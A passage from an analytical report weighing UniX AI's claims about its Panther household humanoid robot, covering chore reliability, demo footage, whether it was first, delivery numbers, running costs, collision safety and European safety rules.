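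Engineers can improve on this by making each step more reliable or by making the robot notice its failures and try again. If it notices a share *d* of its failures and retries once, its chance of completing a step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*.

| Success at the first attempt | Failures noticed and retried once | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 8% |
| 95% | Half | 26% |
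| 95% | Four in five | 55% |
| 95% | All | 88% |
| 99% | None | 61% |
| 99.9% | None | 95% |

To reach 88 per cent without any retries, the robot would have to fail at only one step in 400 instead of one in 20. Making every movement twenty times as reliable is very difficult. It is usually easier for the robot to notice that its gripper is empty and reach for the sock again. So a robot that drops something and picks it up can be better evidence that it can do chores by itself than one that performs a single action perfectly.

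The middle rows of the table show how much depends on the robot noticing its failures. A sock on the floor is easy to see, but a piece of eggshell in the pan or grease left on a plate is not. If UniTouch could catch about four in five failures, a rate close to its accuracy at predicting grips, the robot would still fall well short of 88 per cent. False alarms would also make it waste time repeating steps that had worked.

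In a real home the steps are not independent. One mistake can make the next more likely. For example, the robot might set the pan down off-centre and then miss it with the egg. A retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the afternoon sun is interfering with the cameras, a second look from the same position won't help much.

The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic when failures occur together. Suppose a robot does every step right on 95 per cent of days and every step wrong on the others. Its average success per step is still 95 per cent, but it completes the whole routine on 95 per cent of days, and retries do not help on the bad ones. UniX AI would therefore have to measure complete chores in several homes, because it could not work out Panther's reliability from tests of separate actions.

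Some mistakes also matter far more than others. Leaving one sock under the bed would fail a strict test, but most owners would hardly care. Trying again won't repair a smashed glass, and leaving a hob on may be dangerous even if every other step went well.

An event at the 2026 robot games showed these difficulties in practice. At a Beijing fire brigade, robots had to identify two mock hazardous substances, find and close three open valves, and then use an extinguisher. Each action was fairly simple, but the robots had to complete them in sequence. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* reports that rain and shifting light made it harder for the robots to recognise objects, and that most runs failed partway through.

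### Measured results from other robots

Figure's test in 30 rented homes remains the clearest comparison for Panther because it measured a strict success rate for complete chores. Figure's robot succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. For a chore with 14 equally difficult steps, that means about 96 per cent success per step, including any retries. At the same rate, a 50-step routine would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. This calculation is rough because Figure's three chores were quite different from each other, but it shows that a robot can be good at single steps and still be unreliable over a morning.

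In 2025, Physical Intelligence, the startup whose robot attempted the eight-year-old's tasks, tested a VLA model called π0.5 in unfamiliar homes. It trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and on much more data from other robots and the web. The model first output the next small task in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements to carry it out. UniX AI describes a similar division between UniCortex and UniFlex.

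The researchers tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket. Performance in new homes improved as the number of training homes rose, and with about 100 it was close to that of a model trained on data from the test homes. This supports Yang's argument for collecting varied data. The scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Figure's 56 per cent.

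In November 2025 Physical Intelligence followed this with π*0.6, which learned from demonstrations, its own attempts, and people correcting its mistakes. This extra training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company also reported that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Long chores need this kind of recovery from mistakes, but folding laundry repeats one job, while a morning routine involves a new job every few minutes.

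The BEHAVIOR challenge tests longer chores in simulation, so it can run every team's software on the same tasks. In 2025 its organisers provided 10,000 demonstrations of 50 household activities, or 200 for each. The simulated robot, like Panther, had two arms and a wheeled base. The winning entry scored about 26 per cent, even with credit for partial completion.

Simulated objects do not always behave like real ones, and robot software has improved since then. But the winner had at least 20 times as many demonstrations per activity as Yang says UniFlex needs for a new task. The two claims can both be true if Yang's tasks are as small as closing a door and BEHAVIOR's are as large as cleaning up a kitchen. Several dozen small skills, each learned from ten demonstrations, might be enough to make breakfast, but UniX AI would still have to show that UniCortex can combine them.

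In August 2026, Generalist and Skild AI both reported that their systems had learned new tasks from a single example, which makes Yang's small number more credible than it was a year earlier. But a robot that learns a task quickly may still not do it reliably, and UniX AI has published figures only for learning speed.

### What the household film can show

A robot that looks autonomous in a film may be remotely controlled or repeating a pre-programmed sequence. The NeuroLogica Blog (2025) mentioned the second possibility in a post about NEO.

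UniX AI said it used no "staging, scripting or laboratory constraints", which addresses pre-programming. PCWorld asked whether Panther could make breakfast with the ingredients in any location or needed everything in its place on the counter. The film shows only one arrangement. Filming a second breakfast, with the eggs moved to another shelf and a dirty pan in the sink, would have answered that question better than the company's statement did.

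In its 12 April release, UniX AI never described the household tests as autonomous. It called them "continuous" and "unscripted", which does not rule out a remote operator. Four days earlier, the company had twice described Panther's tea-making for investors as "fully autonomous", so it was willing to use the phrase. The release carried by IPS News says that UniCortex ensures "robust autonomous execution", but that describes the software in general.

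This may just be careless wording. UniX AI's releases are inconsistent about other things, and the company clearly wants readers to believe that Panther does the chores alone. But it could easily say directly that nobody steered the robot at any point in the homes, and the fact that it hasn't is a reason not to assume so.

Fox News reported more cautiously that the company's goal was a machine that could finish full routines "with limited input". That could mean that the owner gives one spoken instruction, or that a person helps with the difficult parts, as 1X openly plans for NEO.

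Panther's short promotional video also condenses a day of housework, so it can't show all of the work from start to finish. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, commented on the editing of a Tesla film in which most shots lasted two or three seconds. "If I don't see a single shot that captures a whole task," he said, it usually suggests that the robot is not doing the task well (NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*). He added that scientific papers always require uncut footage.

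Cuts in a film can hide how often a robot fails at long chores. A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of its steps and never recovers from a failure would complete a 50-step routine just 8 per cent of the time. A crew would need 13 attempts on average to film the routine in one continuous shot. If the crew could film it as ten separate chores of five steps each, it would need an average of only 1.3 takes per chore, and the finished film would look equally successful.

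An uncut film would be better evidence, but viewers would also need to know how many attempts UniX AI made. The company could make 13 attempts and publish only the good one.

### Tea for investors and tea at CES

The tea-making at the Morgan Stanley summit on 31 March is better evidence in one respect, because it was live and the company could not edit out mistakes. It is also the clearest case of UniX AI saying that Panther worked fully autonomously. To make tea, the robot must grip smooth objects, pour liquid and do the steps in the right order.

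But a tea table is much easier to prepare for a robot than a home is. Staff can put the pot and cups in set positions, rehearse in the same room and adjust the software to the lighting. UniX AI did not report how many times Panther made tea that day, how long it took or whether anyone helped between servings. It also named no outside observer who checked that nobody was steering the robot. The demonstration makes it likely that Panther can do a practised task at a fixed station without an operator, but it adds little evidence that Panther can do housework in unfamiliar rooms.

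Yang's remark at CES about bright lights and Wanda's tea-pouring points to a problem that matters more in homes. According to CCTV+, he said the company was working to help its robots adapt to different surroundings. Wanda is the older robot, and its software may have improved by the time Panther poured tea in Shenzhen twelve weeks later. UniX AI has not published a comparison of the two robots under the same lights.

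Lighting in a home varies. In the film, Panther's first chore is to open the curtains, which changes the light in the room where it is about to work. Later it has to recognise a shiny pan under a kitchen lamp and white bedding in direct sun. A system that uses cameras both to find key points and to estimate touch needs clear images for both, so glare could spoil the gripper's aim and its estimate of how hard to squeeze.

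### The missing measurements

Figure also has a product to promote, and it ran its own test. The difference is in what each company disclosed.

| Information | Figure's test, September 2026 | Panther's household tests, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 30 | More than one, number not given |
| Attempts | 420 | Not given |
| Success rate | 56% | Not given |
| Human intervention | A trial failed if a person stepped in for safety | Not given |
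| Time per chore | Visible in some of the footage | Not given |
| Footage | About four hours | A short edited film |

On this evidence, Panther can probably perform many of the actions in its film, some of them without an operator. UniX AI's robots have won a judged cleaning contest, and other companies' machines have done similar chores. It is still unknown whether Panther can perform those actions in sequence in an unfamiliar home without anyone controlling it or intervening. A success rate near Figure's would be respectable for 2026, but it would leave an owner with unfinished chores nearly every day.

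UniX AI could settle much of this question without revealing its software. It could put a fixed camera in the kitchen of each test home, start recording before the robot receives its instructions, and publish every run from one week, including the failures. A second camera pointed at the staff would show whether anyone was holding a controller.

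## Whether Panther was first, and how many have been delivered

UniX AI's claim to be first has to be assessed separately from how well Panther does chores, because a robot that often fails at them could still be the first of its kind in people's homes. The company worded the claim in several ways in April 2026, and some versions are much easier to satisfy than others.

### What each wording requires

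| Source | Wording | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| UniX AI, 8 April, headline | "the world's first service humanoid robot to enter real household deployment" | A household was using a Panther routinely, and no household had used a service humanoid before |
| UniX AI, 8 April, text | "one of the first humanoid robots to move toward real household deployment" | UniX AI was among the first companies to prepare a humanoid for homes |
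| UniX AI, 12 April, headline | "First Real-World Home Deployment of Mass-Produced Humanoid Robot" | UniX AI was making Panthers in series, a household was using one, and no other mass-produced humanoid had reached a home |
| UniX AI, 12 April, text | "mass-producible humanoid robot capable of real household deployment" | A factory could make Panthers in series and the robot could work in a home, whether or not either had happened |
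| UniX AI, 12 April, text | "First real household validation globally" | Nobody had tested a comparable robot in a home |

The strong versions of the claim were in the headlines, and they spread furthest. Rock-Torcivia opened her article by quoting the company on the "first real-home deployment of a mass-produced humanoid robot". But the end of the 8 April release listed "entering real household deployment" among the things UniX AI was still striving for.

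On 16 April the company used another new term, "mass-deployable", in *UniX AI Panther*, a promotional text on the business forum Indie Hackers. This again describes what somebody could do with the robot. The company also said unnamed "industry observers" had noticed a "large-scale real-world rollout". It gave no number for the rollout and named only Suzhou as a place where a Panther had entered a household.

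### Mass-produced or mass-producible

UniX AI's 12 April release gives evidence of production only for the older Wanda 2.0, which the company says reached stable mass production in 2025. To call Panther mass-produced, UniX AI would need to have built it repeatedly for sale, though even a single prototype can be mass-producible if its parts are cheap and easy to assemble.

The term "mass-produced" fits Panther's arms better than the whole robot. UniX AI called them the world's first mass-produced arms with eight degrees of freedom, but it had already described Wanda 2.0's arm the same way in January. If the two robots share an arm, the company could have made hundreds of arms by April and only a few Panthers. In its February report on the new robot, Gasgoo called the arms "mass-producible".

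The term "mass-produced" applies to Wanda and probably to the arms. It may also have applied to Panther by April, since a company that already builds a similar robot can start producing a new model quickly, but UniX AI has not published a production figure to confirm this.

### A test or a customer

The word "deployment" is more problematic, because on 12 April UniX AI reported a completed test. If a successful test counts as a deployment, other companies' tests must count too.

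Physical Intelligence, for example, had tested its robots in three unfamiliar homes in 2025. UniX AI could fairly object that those were research machines, not humanoids on sale to the public, but its claim that "no comparable competitor exists" then depends on which robots it counts as comparable.

Rock-Torcivia named four other companies with robots that can do household chores: 1X, Clone Robotics, Weave and Figure. She noted that the public could not get the Clone and Figure robots and that 1X's NEO was not fully autonomous, but she raised neither objection to Weave.

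UniX AI could avoid this problem by reserving "deployment" for routine use by a customer. That would rule out its competitors' tests, but also the test in its own release. The company would then need a household that had bought or rented a Panther and used it routinely, and it has not named one.

### Pepper and the toys

Other humanoid robots had been in family homes for years before Panther's launch. SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, began selling its Pepper robot to households in Japan in June 2015, and said the first 1,000 sold out in a minute. Pepper has a head, a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Panther also has wheels instead of legs, so UniX AI cannot rule out Pepper as a humanoid for lacking legs.

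Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had made 27,000 Peppers and had stopped production the year before. Many of them greeted customers in shops and banks, so the number in homes was much smaller. Even so, the first batch alone disproves the claim that Panther was the first mass-produced humanoid in real homes, if those words have their ordinary meaning.

Pepper is very different from Panther, however. It is about 1.2 metres tall, and SoftBank designed it to talk with people and respond to their moods. It could gesture with its hands, but it could do almost no housework and could not make a bed or fry an egg.

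Even earlier, in 2004, the toy company WowWee began selling Robosapien, a walking humanoid about 35 centimetres tall, which sold in very large numbers. It is not a serious rival to Panther, and the word "service" in the 8 April headline excludes it. But the 12 April headline omits that word, so Robosapien technically disproves the claim made there.

### UBTECH's own "first"

Less than three months after UniX AI's April releases, the Shenzhen robot maker UBTECH (2026) called its U1 the "World's First Full-Size Mass-Produced Ultra-Bionic Humanoid Robot" in the headline of its launch release. In the text, the company described the U1 series as the first in the world "designed for mass production". UniX AI weakened its claim in almost the same way, from "mass-produced" to "mass-producible".

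The two claims do not conflict, because UBTECH's depends on the word "ultra-bionic", its term for a robot that looks and moves very much like a person. The U1 has silicone skin and comes in a 168-centimetre female version and a 183-centimetre male version, according to Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*. Staff at the launch said it could hold a conversation and keep eye contact, and that UBTECH would sell it only to adults. UBTECH's long list of uses for the robot starts with companionship and ends with "premium domestic service".

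UBTECH said it had more than 13,000 orders on launch day, but none of those robots had reached a buyer. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1, says orders secure 11,000* (2026) places the orders "ahead of first deliveries". The South China Morning Post nevertheless ran Chang's report on the launch under a headline that described the robots as "arriving in homes across China".

Companies can also rank first in sales by choosing what to count. UBTECH says it ranked first in global sales of full-sized humanoids in 2025. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) ranks Unitree first for that year, with more than 5,500 humanoids shipped. Both claims could be true, because UBTECH left out smaller robots.

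### The definitions that leave Panther first

The table compares the main candidates on the conditions in UniX AI's claim. It also adds adult size and useful arms, the two conditions that would best separate Panther from Pepper.

| Condition | Robosapien | Pepper | NEO | U1 | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in series | Yes, from 2004 | Yes, from about 2015 | Yes, from 2026 | Designed for it | The company says so |
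| In customers' homes | Yes | Yes, from 2015 | Not confirmed by early November 2026 | Not by the launch on 30 June 2026 | No named case |
| About as tall as an adult | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the full-body versions | Yes |
| Does several chores with its arms | No | No | Yes, some with a remote operator | Not its main purpose | Yes, in the company's tests |

Panther is not the first humanoid in homes, the first mass-produced one or the first on wheels. If research machines count, it is also not the first two-armed robot to do chores in an unfamiliar home.

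Panther's claim to be first is reasonable under a narrower definition. It may be the first adult-sized humanoid, built in series for sale, whose maker tested it on a range of chores in real homes and announced the result. This claim relies on UniX AI's own account of the tests and of production. It also assumes that no other company had quietly done the same thing earlier, which is difficult to check because most companies don't publish their early home tests.

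The most valuable distinction would be being the first such robot to do chores routinely for a paying family. NEO had probably not achieved this by early November, and the U1 is not a contender. Panther may already have achieved it, but the public evidence does not show that it has.

The narrow definition is reasonable. Pepper was placed in thousands of buildings, but it did not lead to household robots that could make a bed, and a machine that could would be a real step forward. UniX AI could have avoided most of these objections by claiming only the "first adult-sized humanoid tested on several chores", although that is a much weaker headline.

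### What "over 100 a month" counts

UniX AI's best-known production figure is more than 100 robots a month since 2025. In its 12 April release, the company says these are Wanda 2.0 robots that went to hotels, property managers, shops and the education sector, so mostly to businesses. The figure includes no Panthers, but it may be a good sign for Panther because the same company has to buy parts, assemble robots and repair them.

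The figure has also changed meaning from one document to another. In January UniX AI wrote of a "delivery capacity of 100 units per month", meaning the number of robots it could deliver with enough orders. On 8 April it wrote that it had "steadily delivered over 100 units per month" since 2025. Four days later it used both versions in the same release. In its exhibitor entry for IFA Berlin, the company refers to Wanda deliveries "exceeding hundreds of units" a month, which would mean at least 200.

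Deliveries could be well below capacity, since a factory that can make 100 robots a month but has orders for 40 will deliver 40. The January wording is the most cautious, and it appeared when the company had already been in mass production for some time. Unless UniX AI publishes a yearly total, 100 a month is best treated as roughly the upper end of what it delivered in 2025.

The company also has a target of 1,000 a month, but has set no date for reaching it. It says it holds orders worth "hundreds of millions of yuan", without saying how they split between Wanda and Panther. If all of them were for Panthers at the $115,000 that Humanoid.Guide lists, 200 million yuan would pay for about 250 robots, or three months' work at the stated rate. Wanda probably accounts for a large part of the total, so the number of Panthers on order is likely to be lower unless the total is well above 200 million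 yuan.

### UniX AI beside the rest of the industry

Humanoid makers shipped about 19,100 robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua, and China accounted for more than 97 per cent of them. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported on 5 December that the research firm Counterpoint put third-quarter shipments at more than 16,000. The largest maker, Agibot, had produced 15,000 robots by June, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

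| Maker or market | Period | Robots | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniX AI | Each month since 2025 | Over 100 | Wanda 2.0 deliveries, or capacity |
| Unitree | 2025 | Over 5,500 | Humanoids shipped |
| Agibot | Up to June 2026 | 15,000 | Robots produced in total |
| UBTECH | Up to 30 June 2026 | 13,361 | U1 orders |
| China | One year, apparently 2025 | 14,400 | Humanoids shipped |
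| World | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | Humanoids shipped |
| World | Third quarter of 2026 | Over 16,000 | Humanoids shipped |

These totals come from different counts and are not fully consistent. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was above 38,000. Subtracting the third quarter leaves about 22,000 for the first half of the year, about 15 per cent more than Xinhua's figure. The two counts may treat wheeled or small robots differently. Agibot's total may also include more types of robot, since the headline of Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins CSRC Approval for STAR Market IPO* calls the 15,000th machine an "embodied robot", not a humanoid. These differences do not affect the broad comparison with UniX AI.

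At 100 robots a month, UniX AI would have delivered 600 in the first half of 2026, or about 3 per cent of the world total. Agibot's output was much larger. Ticong reported in early April that Agibot had recently reached 10,000 robots, so it made the next 5,000 in about three months, or nearly 1,700 a month.

It is still respectable for a company founded in 2024. Xinhua counts more than 140 humanoid makers in China, so the average maker shipped about 22 robots a month in the first half of 2026. UniX AI's claim to be one of the few companies with three-figure monthly deliveries is therefore believable, if it delivered as many robots as it had the capacity to make.

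UniX AI's position may have weakened since 2025, when a full year at 100 robots a month would have been about 8 per cent of China's 14,400 shipments. The market then grew very quickly, but UniX AI was still giving the same monthly figure in April 2026. At 1,000 a month, it would be among the leaders, with roughly two-thirds of Agibot's third-quarter shipments if Counterpoint is right that Agibot had a 28.8 per cent share.

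Most of these robots did not go to families either. HumanoidMegaHub attributed most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and other public venues. The industry could ship tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026 with almost none going to homes. UniX AI's business with hotels and security firms is normal for the industry, but its claim about homes is unusual.

### How many Panthers there are

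UniX AI has published no count of Panthers delivered. The closest it came was in August, when it said deliveries were steady. One customer it mentioned then, the security firm Certis, is based in Singapore, which somewhat supports the claim of deliveries outside China.

At 100 robots a month, UniX AI would have made about 800 of all kinds between early April, when it announced deliveries, and the start of December. That is a rough upper limit on the number of Panthers. If a quarter of the robots were Panthers, there would be 200. If the company mainly kept building Wandas while it finished the new model, there might be only a few dozen. The total could exceed 800 only if production had risen, which the company would have had good reason to announce.

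Those figures cover hotels and security firms as well as homes. The evidence for homes alone begins with the test. UniX AI referred to more than one household but named no location except Suzhou. Its releases listed overseas markets as targets but did not say that families there had received a Panther.

Later news did not supply the missing information. In July, IFA (2026) listed UniX AI as an exhibitor in the start-up section of its September electronics fair in Berlin. In its exhibitor entry, the company repeated that Panther had "commenced global deliveries" but named no European customer. UniX AI raised 500 million yuan in November, which shows that investors had confidence in the company. They may have seen unpublished sales figures, but the investment is not definite evidence of deliveries to homes.

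Other companies have given the public more details to check. Global Times' *JD.com launches 24-hour unmanned coffee shop in Beijing* (2026) describes a humanoid robot handing over drinks at a named building, in a shop that served 202 cups in one hour. Galbot, another Chinese maker, told Xinhua that its robots were sorting medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies in more than ten cities. The comparison is a little unfair to UniX AI, because a journalist can check for a robot in a coffee shop or pharmacy much more easily than in a private home.

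### What the silence means

Humanoid.Guide's unverified entry describes Panther as an industrial machine and lists its status as "Advanced prototype / pilot industrial deployment". This contradicts the company on almost every point. The directory does not explain how it reached its description, which may be out of date or wrong. UniX AI has always presented Panther as a service robot, so the entry is only slight evidence against home deliveries.

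The lack of any customer account deserves more weight, but how much depends on how many Panthers UniX AI is supposed to have delivered. Wealthy families value their privacy, and a few of them could easily own one without telling a reporter. Among a hundred families, somebody would probably have posted a video, complained about a fault or sold the robot second-hand within eight months.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, makes the difference clear. Suppose the chances that UniX AI had supplied families were even before anyone looked for customers. If *s* is the chance of hearing nothing even though the deliveries happened, and silence is certain if they did not, the probability after hearing nothing is

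*s* / (*s* + 1)

For a hundred families, *s* might be 20 per cent, which lowers the probability from 50 per cent to about 17, while for a single family *s* might be 85 per cent, which lowers it only to 46. The silence is therefore strong evidence against large-scale use in homes, but almost no evidence against one or two private buyers. The values of *s* are guesses, but the conclusion holds for any reasonable choice.

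UniX AI's silence is harder to explain than its customers' silence. The company has publicised its medals and investors, and it could say how many households have a Panther without naming them. The number might be small, which would embarrass a company that had announced the "home commercialization era". UniX AI might also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but it still published its monthly figure for Wanda.

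## What Panther would cost and risk in a household

UniX AI's April releases give no price for Panther, and Live Science could not find one on the company's website. The best available figure is $115,000, from an unverified Humanoid.Guide directory entry that gives no source, so it may be an estimate or a quote to a business. The price of 88,000 yuan (about $12,000) in Chinese coverage is for UniX AI's two-legged Martian line.

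Another Chinese company, UBTECH, charges that much for a consumer humanoid. Its U1 companion robot comes in three versions costing from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan, or roughly $17,000 to $139,000, according to The News International's *UBTech launches U1 humanoid robots for emotional companionship in China* (2026). At $115,000, Panther would be near the top of that range. A family abroad might also have to pay for shipping, import duty, sales tax and installation.

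### The cost of an hour's work

The price means more when it is spread over the work a robot does. A simple formula for the cost of each hour is

(*P* + *R*) / *H* + *sw*

Here *P* is the price, *R* is the cost of repairs over the robot's life and *H* is the number of hours it works in that time. The last term is the cost of supervision, where *s* is the share of each hour in which a person has to watch or help and *w* is that person's hourly wage.

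If a family keeps the robot for five years and gets 20 hours of useful work from it every week, it will work 5,200 hours. At $115,000, each hour would cost about $22 before repairs. 1X's NEO, priced at $20,000, would cost less than $4 an hour on the same assumptions.

The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions. Repairs cost 10 per cent of the purchase price each year, and supervision takes 15 minutes of each hour at $25 an hour. Both estimates are illustrative because neither company has published enough data to replace them.

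| Assumptions over five years | $115,000 robot | $20,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours a week | $22 | $4 |
| 10 hours a week | $44 | $8 |
| 5 hours a week | $88 | $15 |
| 20 hours a week, with repairs | $33 | $6 |
| 20 hours a week, with supervision | $28 | $10 |
| 10 hours a week, with repairs and supervision | $73 | $18 |

The number of hours of use affects the hourly cost most for the expensive robot. Electricity would add only about five cents an hour for a robot drawing 240 watts, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A short working life would add much more. If the family replaced the $115,000 robot after three years, each hour would cost $37 even at 20 hours a week, and a product this new may not last that long.

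If Panther takes four times as long as a person to do housework, 20 hours of its work a week would replace only five hours of human work, and each of those five hours would cost about $88. Physical Intelligence's robot took at least four times as long as a person on most of its household tasks. A buyer cannot yet do this calculation properly without timings for Panther's chores.

Over five years, $115,000 comes to about $442 a week, which would pay a cleaner for nearly 15 hours at $30 an hour. Unlike Panther, a cleaner could also go upstairs. Panther would be worth the money only if it did a great deal of work, or if the owner valued something a cleaner can't offer, such as tidying the kitchen at two in the morning.

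Supervision is the other weak point. If somebody has to stand beside the robot the whole time, the hourly cost at 20 hours of use a week rises to $47, and that person could probably have finished the chore sooner alone. Owners who supervised it themselves would pay no wage, but they would lose the free time they bought it for.

### What wealthy households would be buying

Panther costs $115,000, so it makes sense for UniX AI to aim at wealthy households in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. A family that already pays a full-time housekeeper could afford one, and might accept an unreliable robot for the novelty or to have fewer strangers in the house.

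Such a family is less likely to save money. The housekeeper would still have to shop, deal with visitors and work on the floors a wheeled robot cannot reach. A second Panther for the upstairs bedrooms would bring the bill to $230,000.

Repairs could also be difficult outside China, since an owner in Dubai or Houston cannot easily ship an 80-kilogram robot back to Suzhou. UniX AI says it provides robot services "across the full lifecycle", which should include maintenance, but its April releases mention no service centre in any of the three markets. A wealthy buyer would probably care more about how soon a technician could arrive than about a few thousand dollars on the price.

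### What happens in a collision

A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. At 1.5 metres per second, an 80-kilogram Panther has 90 joules of kinetic energy, and a 30-kilogram robot such as NEO has about 34. At the higher top speed that Live Science reports, 1.89 metres per second, Panther has about 143 joules.

Speed affects kinetic energy more than mass does because the formula squares speed. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts Panther's energy to 10 joules, less than a third of the lighter robot's at full speed. At about 0.9 metres per second, Panther would carry the same energy as the lighter robot at full speed.

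The difference in mass also matters less if the person can move, because some of the robot's energy then goes into pushing the person along. The energy left to cause injury or damage depends on *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂), where the two masses are those of the robot and the person. At 1.5 metres per second, for a 15-kilogram toddler standing in the open, it is about 14 joules with Panther and 11 with the lighter robot. But if the toddler is against a wall, nearly all of the robot's energy, 90 joules for Panther or 34 for the lighter robot, has to go into the child, the wall and the robot. A heavy robot is therefore most dangerous in the narrow spaces where UniX AI says Panther works well.

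Impacts with the same energy can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what hits the person. A padded panel spreads the force over a larger area than a metal corner does. Humanoid.Guide lists an aluminium-alloy frame and a composite outer shell for Panther, which sounds harder than NEO's soft body.

A robot can avoid many collisions by stopping in time. Humanoid.Guide estimates that Panther responds to its cameras in under 100 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. If it then slows at two metres per second squared, an illustrative rate for a robot that must not tip over, it travels another 56 centimetres and stops 71 centimetres from where it first saw a child. At 0.5 metres per second, the total stopping distance is 11 centimetres.

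A fast computer helps protect a child only if the robot sees the child. For a robot working near people, a low speed limit is better protection because it still helps when the cameras miss someone.

Force sensing addresses a different danger, that of a gripper closing slowly on a finger. The gripper has almost no kinetic energy, but its motor can keep squeezing, so the robot needs to detect the resistance, stop pushing and let go. UniX AI says in the release carried by IPS News that UniTouch makes "precision, compliance, and force control" practical. Force control is the right kind of feature for this danger, but the company doesn't give the maximum force of the arms and gripper or the distance Panther needs to stop.

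### Hot pans, children and pets

Panther would do most of its work with its arms, and what it holds may be more dangerous than the robot itself. A frying pan of hot oil can cause a severe burn even if the arm is moving very slowly. Stopping suddenly might spill the oil, so the software needs a gentler way to stop when the robot is carrying something hot. The gripper should also keep hold of the pan if the power fails.

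Panther's lift creates a risk that a fixed-height robot does not have. The upper body could come down on a hand, a crawling baby or a cat, and a camera in the head may not detect them. The robot would need sensors around its base, or a lift that stops as soon as it meets resistance.

Children and pets also behave in ways that engineers do not plan for. A toddler might hang from an arm, climb on the base or put a toy in the gripper. A dog might attack the robot or run between its wheels. UniX AI's 12 April release describes people and pets as "dynamic interference" that makes chores harder to complete, but does not explain how Panther avoids hurting them.

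1X would not accept families with young children in its home tests this year, even though its robot is much lighter than Panther. UniX AI has announced no similar rule for Panther. A cautious owner could keep the robot out of any room with a small child in it, but then it couldn't help at many family breakfasts.

Water is a smaller concern. In the household film, Panther washes its grippers in a sink and cleans a toilet, but Humanoid.Guide lists no rating for how well the robot keeps out water and dust.

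### The standard for service robots

An existing safety standard, ISO 13482, fits Panther reasonably well. It was published in 2014 and, according to the European standards site StandICT.eu, covers personal care robots outside medicine. Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute, included it in an October 2025 guide to humanoid safety, whose definition of a humanoid includes robots on wheels.

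Under the standard, a maker should first remove the robot's hazards by design where it can, for instance by rounding a sharp edge or using a weaker motor. It should then add protections against the hazards that remain, such as an emergency stop and limits on speed and force. Finally, it must warn the user in the instructions about any danger that is left. The hazards include battery charging, loss of balance, wrong decisions by the software and contact with moving parts. Where appropriate, the maker must also consider pets and property.

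ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition, which would replace the current one, as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The new edition covers both personal and commercial service robots, and bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch. This could suit a company that sells the same robot to hotels and families.

ISO 13482 is voluntary, and ISO does not certify robots itself. A maker can say it followed the standard, but a report from an independent testing laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

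### What European law requires

If UniX AI sells Panther in the European Union, each robot has to meet the machinery rules in force when it first reaches the market. Until 19 January 2027, those rules are in the Machinery Directive of 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces that directive the next day. A Panther that first reaches the EU market in February 2027 therefore has to meet the new rules, even if the company sold an identical one there in December 2026.

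Under the new regulation, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the essential health and safety requirements. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the manufacturer then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and supplies instructions that users can easily understand. The manufacturer issues the declaration itself, and for many machines no outside body has to check it.

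The law firm Baker McKenzie says the EU wanted the regulation to address new risks from autonomous mobile machinery and AI. Under it, a machine that moves by itself outside a fenced area must be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Makers must also protect safety functions against tampering.

It requires an outside assessment for certain safety systems that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change. This could affect Panther if a learned model decides when the robot must stop for a person. Using a simpler system for that job, such as a laser scanner that stops the wheels whenever anything comes too close, might avoid the requirement and would probably be safer.

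The standards that would help humanoid makers comply are running late. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide for Robot Magazine to five ISO texts meant to cover humanoid and legged mobile robots, none of which had been published when the guide was written. The delay is likely to be a bigger problem for walking robots than for Panther, which can rely more on ISO 13482.

In 2026 the EU also removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that directly regulates high-risk AI, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules, according to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*.

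Ståhl and Romani worry about the period in between. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out, so the emergency brake never engages, and nobody has a record that would show why. A family would have the same difficulty if Panther failed to recognise a child. The general machinery rules still provide some protection in Europe in the meantime, but the specific duties for AI are weaker than the EU first planned.

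### Certificates for Panther and a rival

Neither of UniX AI's two longer April releases mentions a safety certificate for Panther. Humanoid.Guide's entry lists the robot as safe with humans but cites no test. UniX AI may have certificates it has not publicised. It would need at least a declaration of conformity to sell Panther legally in Europe, and a European buyer should ask to see it.

Another Chinese company, AiMOGA, has got further with certification for its humanoid, Mornine. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that TÜV Rheinland, an independent testing organisation, certified Mornine under European rules for machinery and radio equipment. Mornine also passed two parts of EN 18031, a European standard for cybersecurity and data protection in connected devices.

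These certificates show that outside engineers examined Mornine's machinery, electronics and radio links. A test covers only the uses the maker has declared, so they do not prove that Mornine is safe with a hot pan in a family kitchen. UniX AI announced its home deployment more than six months later, and similar certificates would have supported the announcement better than the investors' reactions quoted in it.

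### Who can see what Panther sees

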